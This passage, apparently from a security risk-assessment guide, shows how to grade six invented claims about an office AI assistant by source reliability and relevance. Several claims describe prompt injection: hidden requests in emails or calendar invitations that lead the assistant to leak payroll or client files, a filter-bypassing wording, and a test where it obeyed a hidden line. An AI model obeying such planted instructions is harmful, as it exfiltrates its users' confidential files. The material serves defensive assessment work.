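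Lists of weaknesses get low grades, and Khlaaf (2023) makes a similar criticism of lists of AI harms in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She objects that collections of every possible harm don't show how the harms apply to a particular system, what they would lead to or how probable they are. She proposes describing the conditions in which a system should operate, an idea she takes from self-driving cars. For the office assistant, the description would include who can write to the mailbox, which folders the assistant can open and where it can send files. The assessors could then go through a general list and cross out whatever can't happen under those conditions.

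### Six claims about the office assistant

The six claims below are invented examples, each from a different input. Their Admiralty grades reflect the assessors' first checks. NIST's relevance scale applies to threat events, so claims about weaknesses have no rating on it.

| Claim | Input | Admiralty grade | Relevance | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider sent a hidden request for payroll files to a partner company's copy of the assistant | Attack history | B2 | Expected | Threat statement |
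| A similar assistant leaked a firm's client files through a calendar invitation | Press: three trade websites | C3 | Possible | Held for checking |
| A certain wording in a calendar invitation gets past the assistant's filter | Online discussion | F3 | None | Held for checking |
| The assistant sent a file to the wrong Sam last week | Staff survey | F1 | Confirmed | Threat statement |
| The assistant's document connector lets outsiders run commands | List of known flaws | B2 | Not used | Weakness list |
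| The assistant obeyed a hidden line in 3 of 20 tests | Testing | B1 | Not used | Weakness list |

The partner company has given accurate warnings before, so it gets a B. A security firm has described the same email to its own customers, but it may have heard about the email from the partner. The claim gets a 2 because the two accounts may not be independent. It goes into the outsider's row of the threat statement as evidence that someone is trying this on companies with the same assistant, though one attempt doesn't show how many more to expect.

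The three trade websites all quote one press release from a company that sells email filters, so they count as one report. The assessors don't yet know whether the leak happened. They can ask the named firm or look for a court filing. If the firm confirms the leak and describes what happened, the assessors can move the claim to the threat statement.

The forum post comes from a new account, so its source gets an F. Attackers have got past similar filters before, so the claim doesn't conflict with anything known and gets a 3 rather than a 6, which NATO reserves for cases where no other grade is possible. The post doesn't fit anywhere on NIST's scale, because even Possible requires a "somewhat credible" source and the assessors know nothing about this one.

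The survey answer also came from a source with no track record, an employee whom nobody had asked before. But the assessors found the message in the sent folder, which is evidence independent of her memory, so they can raise the claim to a 1. F1 is an unusual but useful grade, because a team that judged the claim by its source would have ignored her. Her instruction was vague, so the event supports the row for the busy employee. It also points to a weakness for the other list, which is that the assistant doesn't ask which Sam the user means.

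The connector's maker announced the flaw, and the CVE list has an entry for it. The entry repeats the maker's announcement, so it isn't a second source and the claim stays at 2. Whether the flaw applies to this office matters more. The administrator checked and found the affected version installed. If the office had already updated the connector, the claim could still be true, but it wouldn't belong on the office's list of weaknesses.

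The test result gets a 1 because the assistant's log shows the three messages independently of the tester's notes. The result doesn't belong in the threat statement, because only the tester sent those emails. The partner's report describes an outsider who sends such emails, so the assessors can pair that threat with the weakness found in the test.

The forum post about calendar invitations may not be independent support for the press release, because it appeared two days later and its author may have read about the trick. The assessors can send the invitation to their test copy this afternoon. If it works, they will add the weakness to the list whoever wrote the post, but they will still not know whether the other firm lost any files.
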